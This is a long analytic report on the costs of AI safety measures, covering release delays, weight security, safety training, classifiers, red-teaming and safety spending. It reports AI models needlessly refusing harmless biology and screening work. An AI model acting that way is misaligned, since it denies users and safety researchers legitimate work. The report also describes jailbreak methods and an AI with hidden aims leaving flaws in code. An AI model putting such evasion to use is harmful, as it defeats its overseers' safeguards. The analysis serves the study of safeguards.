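Anthropic has kept the two-part arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was open to all and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In Anthropic's published results for the next version, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference of 0.7 percentage points to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The difference would be far larger on a test made up of virology questions.

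### What a delay costs

Anthropic preferred blocking too many requests to waiting. A simple formula helps explain why:

Cost of delay = (months of delay × monthly profit) + value of customers lost for good

Monthly profit here means the profit the new model would add to what customers already pay for the old one. As in the earlier example of two months of testing, we assume the successor arrives on its original date.

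Take an invented developer whose new model would attract 10,000 business customers, each worth $5,000 a month in extra profit, or $50 million a month in total. It holds the model back for three months. If no rival releases anything comparable, the customers wait and none leave:

(3 × $50 million) + $0 = $150 million

Now suppose a rival releases an equally good model after one month, and 15% of the customers move to it permanently. Each of those 1,500 would otherwise have stayed for two years after the delayed release, so together they were worth 1,500 × $5,000 × 24, or $180 million:

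(3 × $50 million) + $180 million = $330 million

The second term counts only profit after the delay ends, since the first term already includes what those customers would have paid during the delay. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance of such a rival, its expected cost is $222 million. The length of time customers would stay away is the least certain number. If they came back after four months, the permanent loss would become a temporary one of $30 million, and the expected cost would fall to $180 million.

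A rival's release can more than double the cost of waiting. It also reduces the benefit of waiting, because people with bad intentions can then use the rival's model.

In the same example, a partial restriction can cost much less than withholding the model. If the developer sells only to vetted customers who would supply 10% of the profit, three months of waiting cost $135 million instead of $150 million. If it releases the model to everyone with a filter that drives away 5% of the profit, the cost over three months is $7.5 million, and a rival has much less chance to win its customers. The filter is good value if it stops nearly as much harm as withholding the model would, and a developer under commercial pressure has a strong motive to believe that it does.

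Few figures are available for the profit from a single model, but the cost of idle equipment gives some idea of the scale. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre one year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or roughly $42 million per month of delay. A developer that holds back a finished model avoids part of that loss because it can still use its chips for research or to run older models.

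### Protecting the weights

Filters and vetting are useless against someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can run the model without them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and set out five security levels, each adding to the one below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
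|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, commercial security software, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on guarded servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
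| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The lower levels mostly require standard products and good habits. From SL4 up, security begins to interfere with research, and RAND expects "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency". The experts disagreed most about these measures. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the developer limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

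They also argued over limiting how fast data can leave a system. Model weights are much larger than ordinary text answers, so a limit could slow the copying of weights while letting answers through. At one megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. Supporters thought this would hardly affect legitimate use, but opponents expected severe disruption and little protection.

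RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3, well below the level needed to stop a determined state. Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 have not shortened much since. The SL5 Task Force is a group of specialists from across the industry. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, one of its leaders set the goal of making SL5 possible for US laboratories within three years. Ten months later, the group was aiming for 2028 or 2029.

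The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), shows where the time and money would go. Its measures are designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer would keep the weights in a shielded building on a network with no outside connection. It would interview and monitor the staff with the most sensitive access, and restrict what they could do after leaving. Chips would need new security features that take manufacturers years to design.

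Any large amount of data leaving that building would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, or force it to carry updates between them by hand, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an open question, and it may be the plan's largest burden because it would slow the developer's main work. The task force therefore wants companies to prepare the buildings and hardware now and switch to full SL5 only when they need it, within six months of deciding to, so that they pay for construction early but delay the loss of productivity.

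*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, one of the RAND study's leaders, put the price of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. That sum appears to cover whole AI data centres, so the extra cost of security would be only part of it. Nevo suggested that the US government own the facilities and start with small pilots that run models but do not train them. Taxpayers would then share the cost. Waiting could raise the cost, because companies are building data centres at a record pace and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

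Much of the harm from weak security would fall on people outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and likewise concluded that laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle. They recommend public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from this advice, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

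The case for spending so much also depends on what a thief would gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that if developers improve models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each request, stolen weights are worth less because the thief still has to pay most of the running costs. This makes theft by criminals with few chips less worrying, but a state with large data centres could afford the computation. Thiergart and colleagues expect future models to be most valuable for research inside the laboratory, and a rival state could use a stolen copy the same way to catch up.

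### Lost access, concentrated power and commercial gain

Restricted access gives developers power over outsiders. When Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, some of the world's largest technology companies received months of help in securing their products, while smaller competitors waited. The choice was defensible, since flaws in widely used software endanger more people, but a private company made it rather than a public body. Government control also has dangers, as the sudden suspension of Fable 5 showed. Independent researchers depend for access on the company they want to examine, and may hesitate to publish criticism if the company can end that access.

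A rival can also cancel much of the benefit of restricting a model by releasing an equally capable one without safeguards. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have similar capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Even so, a temporary restriction can do lasting good if people use the time well, because a flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs stays repaired after the rival's release. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 offered less of this protection, because no software patch could stop readers from believing fake news.

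Many restrictions that improve safety also serve a developer's commercial interests. Keeping a model on its own servers lets a company charge for every request and stops competitors from using the weights for free, and basic security protects its trade secrets. The cost of safety is only the cost of going beyond what the company would do for commercial reasons, such as the revenue lost by refusing paying customers and the expense of defending against attacks that would mainly harm people outside the company.

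The two motives can be hard to separate. Fable 5's classifiers also look for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic justifies blocking this on safety grounds, because the copy might reach the public without safeguards, but blocking it also protects the company's revenue. Similarly, Anthropic's hidden limits on people building language models could both slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and hold back its competitors.

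## What do other safeguards cost, and are they getting cheaper?

As routine safeguards, frontier developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and what models answer, and test each model before release. Refusal training and filtering can now take very little compute, and much of their remaining burden falls on users, who lose some capability and have harmless requests refused.

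### Safety training

To train a model for safety, a developer collects harmful requests paired with good refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it imitates the refusals. The developer can also let the model write its own answers and reward the safe ones. People or other models have to write and grade the examples, and the training uses compute. Safety training can also damage other abilities, because the weights that produce refusals are also used to solve mathematics problems.

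Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first studied this alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They used mild methods, such as an opening prompt with examples of good behaviour, and found no loss of performance in large models. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the InstructGPT results mentioned earlier, in which people preferred a small model trained to follow instructions to the much larger GPT-3. This training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing in ordinary pre-training text recovered much of the loss. Jan Leike estimated that the training made up 5–20% of the total cost of OpenAI's instruction-following GPT-3, counting engineers, raters and compute.

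Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the open reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The DirectRefusal examples had a short fixed thought before a flat refusal, while the SafeChain examples had long reasoning before the refusal. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science. SafeChain did less damage but also prevented less harm. For example, when asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, the SafeChain version still tried to answer but no longer found the right word.

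The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, which comes to less than $3 at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that looked only at its compute bill would therefore miss nearly all of the cost.

Xie and colleagues suspected that such examples do damage because other models or people wrote them, in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. When a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rephrased the examples in its own words before training on them, it kept much more of its reasoning ability.

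Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training calculation. Each training step moves the weights in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety **s** and the direction that improves reasoning **r**. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product **s·r** is negative, the method removes the part of **s** that points against **r**:

corrected **s** = **s** − (**s·r** / **r·r**) **r**

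Suppose a model has only two weights, with **r** = (1, 0) and **s** = (−1, 2). The safety step would undo some reasoning progress on the first weight. The corrected step is (0, 2), which keeps the safety gain on the second weight and leaves the first unchanged. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

| Source | Model | Safety training | Average reasoning or general score | Safety result |
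|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | Safe answers: 38.3% → 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rephrased | 57.8 → 48.7 | Safe answers: 38.3% → 96.3% |
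| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | Average safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 |

The teams used different tests, so rows from different teams are not directly comparable. Still, careful methods can evidently remove most of the average loss, although a model can lose much more than the average on a particular skill. Sun and colleagues' model improved slightly in general knowledge but fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They also used 1,024 chips to apply the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 86.6 to 85.3.

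Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. A large developer can mix safety examples with other training and check for damage along the way, so losses of 30 points or more are probably weak evidence about commercial products.

### Needless refusals

A model that still reasons well becomes less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of them, and after safety training it refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The reasoning score of 64.8 in the table seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since their safety scores match. On these figures, the method nearly eliminated the loss of reasoning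 ability but left the model refusing far more harmless requests than it did before safety training.

Ordinary users get far fewer refusals, because most of what they ask doesn't look dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real conversations: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals may have been justified.

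Specialists have a harder time with refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in groups of three. Each group set the same task for increasingly dangerous targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

A high refusal rate did not always reflect good judgement. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored best, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting dangerous targets any better, which suggests that the change mainly affected harmless work. Low refusal rates can be worse, as three models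 refused only about 1% of the time on 15 requests that any well-designed model should reject. One weakness of the scoring is that it counts refusing a legitimate study of a toxin as correct.

Needless refusals do more harm when AI agents carry out long tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If an agent needs 20 steps and the model needlessly refuses 5% of them at random, it will finish only 36% of its tasks. Refusals can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

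### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter does not change the main model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version at Anthropic. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. The list allowed high-school chemistry, for instance, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. One classifier checked each request, and the other rescored the answer after every token and could cut it off. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that failed rose from 14% to more than 95%.

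This protection added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, because a second AI system had to read everything. It also caused an extra 0.38% of requests from real users to be refused.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which starts with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. For one open model, by the paper's estimate, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, which reads the request and answer together.

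| | First version, as published in 2025 | Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 23.7% on top of the model's own | Baseline | 3.5% of the baseline; about 1% on top of the model's own |
| Real requests refused | 0.38% | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious breaches per million attempts | – | 18.7 | 5.1 |

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The new design accounts for only part of that drop, since the rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%. Refusals fell by about a third compared with that version. The saving in compute is much larger on either comparison.

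Filters have become cheaper, but users don't encounter fewer of them. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It chose to block more because a mistake with a more capable model could do more damage.

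How much safeguards affect performance depends on the task. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. That gap is 5.1 points, compared with 0.7 points between the next versions on scientific research tasks.

Making a filter more transparent can also make it less convenient for users. After complaints about the hidden limits on people building language models, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined them. Outside testers had trouble as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some also held back their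 private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

### Testing before release

One common test is red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417). At an assumed $100 an hour, 4,720 hours of expert labour would cost $472,000. The exercise also exposed an ordinary engineering mistake that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

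Other tests need paid participants or a lot of computing. In a human trial, one group of novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, while another group uses only the internet. If 100 people each worked 40 hours at $50 an hour, their wages would come to $200,000, not counting laboratory space and supervision. In a large agent evaluation, the model itself works through long tasks. Suppose it attempts 200 tasks ten times each, using 5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens per attempt. At Fable 5's launch prices, each attempt would cost $60 and the whole evaluation $120,000. The developer would pay less because it has to cover only its own computing costs.

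These figures are invented, but they are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model. Delay could cost far more, as in the earlier example, where a two-month delay for testing cost $120 million in revenue.

Rare failures are hard to test for. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme, participants found 13 serious breaches of the older filter in 695,000 attempts and one breach of the newest in 198,000. If the newest filter were no better than the older one, we would expect 3.7 breaches in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. To show with 95% confidence that breaches occur less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a breach. Even that result would apply only to attackers like the testers. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools, found jailbreaks that worked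 across many questions on an intermediate version of the filter, while the programme's participants had found none that got full answers to every question.

AI can generate attacks and grade the answers, which makes each test cheaper. But better safeguards fail less often, so measuring their failure rate takes more tests. Testing also continues after release. Anthropic opened a new programme for outsiders to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and promised staff and compute for government testers.

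### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

Developers could spend far more on each safeguard if they applied it only where it matters. If a share *p* of tasks costs *k* times as much as usual, the total cost rises by:

*p* × (*k* − 1)

This gives the 9% increase in the earlier example, where 1% of tasks cost ten times as much. If every task cost ten times as much, the total would rise by 900%. A safeguard that multiplied costs by 100 would add only 9.9% if the developer used it on one task in a thousand. A company could probably survive a 9% increase, but with a 900% increase it would soon lose its customers to rivals.

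The formula leaves out the cost of finding the dangerous tasks. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's filter, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier that cost three times as much to run. The first screening accounted for about 77% of the total cost, but the later probe made it almost free.

Sorting also has to be accurate. Suppose that 1% of tasks are dangerous, but the developer has to flag 10% to catch nearly all of them. A safeguard that makes each flagged task cost ten times as much then raises total costs by 90%, instead of the 9% it would add if only the dangerous tasks were flagged. If the sorting misses a tenth of the dangerous tasks, spending more on the flagged ones won't make the missed ones safer.

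Harmful requests can be hard to recognize in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A weapons maker can present the same work as medical research. Anthropic consulted experts on new rules, but its narrower August filter still blocked professional work in virology. Attackers can also divide a request into pieces that look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that hides fragments of a forbidden question across a piece of software, so the model has to reassemble the question before answering.

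Danger is easier to recognize when it comes from the actions an AI agent can take, whatever the user intends. A company can decide in advance that only specially vetted agents may change a model's training or make large payments, just as it lets only a few employees use its bank account. This works less well against an AI with hidden aims, because it could leave a flaw in routine code that a critical system later uses. Concentrating the cost of safeguards is therefore most promising for a short list of known, powerful actions, and much weaker against deliberate deception by people or the AI.

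### When a safeguard pays for itself

The alignment tax is negative when a safety technique improves the product by more than it costs, as InstructGPT's training did. Before that training, GPT-3 mainly continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with more questions. A small model that people prefer to a large one is also much cheaper to run. Later, Nathan Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 trained purely to be helpful, and it suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so the training that changed this behaviour had commercial value too.

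In both cases customers notice the benefit in everyday use, and companies can measure it. Safeguards against rare disasters lack this advantage. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $50 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society would gain an expected $500 million a year, ten times the cost. But in almost every year there would have been no catastrophe even without the safeguard, so customers would see no difference, and a trial comparing the product with and without it would show only the expense.

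Companies also have a strong incentive to adopt the measures that pay for themselves first. The measures they leave out will therefore tend to be the ones with a positive tax, and the success of InstructGPT is little evidence of what those would cost. A filter whose only effect is to prevent a biological attack does nothing for sales, even if it adds only 1% to computing costs. Most customers never notice it, and a biologist with a legitimate question may get a worse answer.

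## How much do developers spend on safety, and why do they stop there?

Safety measures that bring in no revenue compete with other work for a developer's chips and staff. In a rare public estimate, Anthropic said safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

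### One week at Anthropic

The estimate appeared in September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that compute is worth tracking because it shows where a developer is concentrating its effort and because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

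The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it left out projects that improve both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total effort on safety. A researcher might spend a month working out why a model lied in a test and use only a few chips, while a single pre-training run uses tens of thousands.

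Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the week in July was typical of the quarter, safety research compute cost less than:

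6% × $10 billion = $600 million

The true cost was probably well below that, because part of the $10 billion went to serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses Anthropic's 2026 accounts to estimate that serving paying customers took no more than 27–38% of its compute spending. If R&D took the remaining 62–73%, safety research compute cost about $370–440 million. That is between 2% and 3% of the quarter's revenue of almost $17 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

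The week may not have been typical. A large training run that doubled R&D compute in August, for example, would have halved the safety share even if safety projects kept all their chips. The dollar cost of safety research is also uncertain because the price of a chip-hour depended on which contract supplied the chip. About half of the quarter's bill, $5 billion, was for short-term capacity that cost far more than chips under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体.

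These financial figures come from the S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the same chips can serve any purpose, and names research, model development, customers and internal use as the purposes, without listing safety separately. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff. That breakdown has no safety category either, and neither do Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares. The estimate for Anthropic also doesn't separate pay from other expenses, so it can't be used to work out what share of the payroll goes to safety. That share could be well above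 6% if safety researchers use fewer chips than their colleagues.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fixed amount of compute, while OpenAI's total was growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by the time of the pledge, used 100 units in the following year, and then tripled its use each year, the rate at which You estimates its compute spending has grown. Over four years it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. The pledge would cover 20 of them, or 0.5%. OpenAI could have kept its pledge and still devoted a far smaller share of its compute to this research than the headline suggested.

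OpenAI apparently fell short of its compute pledge to the Superalignment team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed insiders, that the team never received close to the promised compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, the team's co-lead, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. This account rests on a departing leader and anonymous sources, and the amount of compute the team received remains unknown. The episode shows that a pledge of compute does little to bind a company when nobody outside can check the allocation.

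### Counting publications

Outsiders can count publications more easily than chips. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then traced how the share of safety work at each company changed over time.

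Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. But the samples are small, and even the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke says the count accurately measures something with a "dubious connection" to what people want to know.

Readers of the post found more specific problems with the count. It missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it treats its main product. The companies also keep most research on improving frontier models secret but release much of their safety work. If a developer runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the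 safety projects, safety makes up 10% of its research but 44% of its publications. A change in what a company chooses to publish could produce all three of Finke's trends.

Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as an alternative, in which an independent panel grades companies' practices against a list of indicators. Unlike a count of titles, grades can reflect quality, but they don't measure how much a company spends.

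### What counts as safety work?

Any estimate of safety spending depends on which work counts as safety. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for R&D. Of these, 60 go to work whose only purpose is safety, and 150 go to work that helps with both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. The safety share is 6% if the developer excludes the mixed work, as Anthropic did, 13.5% if it counts half of it, and 21% if it counts all of it.

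The reported share of compute spent on safety also depends on the denominator and on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company's compute disclosure. Capability R&D takes 64%, other R&D (which includes safety research) 4%, safeguard classifiers 4% and customers 19%, and much of the rest is idle. The other R&D is about 6% of R&D compute but 4% of all compute, and including the classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8%. A company could truthfully publish any of these percentages.

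People also want different definitions for different purposes. A company that wants credit for its safety work benefits from a broad definition of safety. Someone who wants to limit capability growth needs a broad definition of capability, because a company under a limit could relabel its projects. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) take the second position. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track what improves capability, and would rather count a harmless project as capability research than let one that improves capability escape the limit. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would be a poor way to measure safety effort, because much safety research needs little compute.

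Some of the largest costs of safety are not counted in the share of compute spent on it, under any definition. Anthropic gave up revenue when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, but it used no extra research compute. Guards, shielded buildings and slower internal procedures protect the weights, and they don't appear in R&D compute either. The 6% is best read as a low estimate of only one activity, safety research that needs chips.

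### How much would be enough?

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI R&D spending to go to AI safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That is more than five times safety's share of Anthropic's compute, though R&D budgets also include salaries, and the proposed third also covers ethical use. The figure is a judgement about priorities rather than the result of a cost-benefit calculation.

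Gan's economic model follows a single developer over the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator can move compute from serving customers to safety research. Reducing the value of customers' services over the period by 11.5% would allow a constant safety share of almost 15%. If the developer instead does more of the safety work early, so that the knowledge protects everything it builds later, the same loss to customers cuts the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

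These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says plainly that it is not an estimate. The model also assumes diminishing returns. Half of what safety researchers learn requires no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so that:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

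Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. More compute is still worthwhile in the model because the danger is so large that even modest progress prevents a lot of expected harm. Someone who assumes a risk of 0.1% would have much less reason to take services away from customers.

The economist Charles Jones asked the question for a whole society. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value US policymakers place on preventing a death, around $10 million. They use such figures to decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth:

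1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person per year, or roughly 5% of GDP. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect "spent" about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 figure applies only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fifth, the most society should pay falls to $20,000 per person, or about 1% of GDP a year over the same period. Jones's full model accounts for how effective the spending is, and in most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even with no value placed on future generations.

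*preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary, describes a main case in which the United States should spend about four times its defence budget to reduce the risk from AI. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year if the assumed risk is halved, or to 5.9% if spending can cut the risk by only 20% instead of by half. Valuing the lives of future generations raises it to 29.5%.

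*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts 1% of US GDP at about $290 billion a year. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means that spending should be more than 1,000 times as high, which would imply current spending below $290 million a year. On the estimate above, Anthropic's safety research compute alone passed that sum in one quarter of 2026. But even the upper limit of $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year, is less than 1% of what Jones's lower figure would justify. Other developers, governments and charities also spend money on safety, but to close the gap they would have to spend more than 100 times Anthropic's upper limit.

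### Objections to Jones's calculation

Jones's answer depends on the estimated risk of extinction, and experts' estimates differ by factors of hundreds or more. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, removing it is worth $1,000 per person, or $50 a year over two decades, which is less than 0.1% of GDP. Because the calculation starts from an assumed level of risk, it cannot persuade someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

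It also assumes that money can buy safety. Few people know how to do safety research well, so if a government suddenly offered $290 billion a year, the money would mostly push up their salaries at first. The amount researchers could use productively next year is probably much smaller than the amount worth paying if the research worked. One commenter on Finke's post made a more extreme and less plausible objection, arguing that no company's safety team does anything that could prevent human extinction, and that the teams make it harder to get the companies shut down. If that were true, more spending would achieve nothing or make matters worse.

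Using an ordinary value of life is also questionable. Economists infer the $10 million figure from how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, or accept for small increases. It may be too low for extinction, which would also end families, institutions and every future generation. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Jones at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics.

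AI could also save lives, which complicates the case for any measure that delays it. In a separate set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for very fast economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, people should accept a 33% risk. If the benefit shrinks faster, which Jones thinks is more realistic for people who already live well, they should accept a risk of 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even very cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

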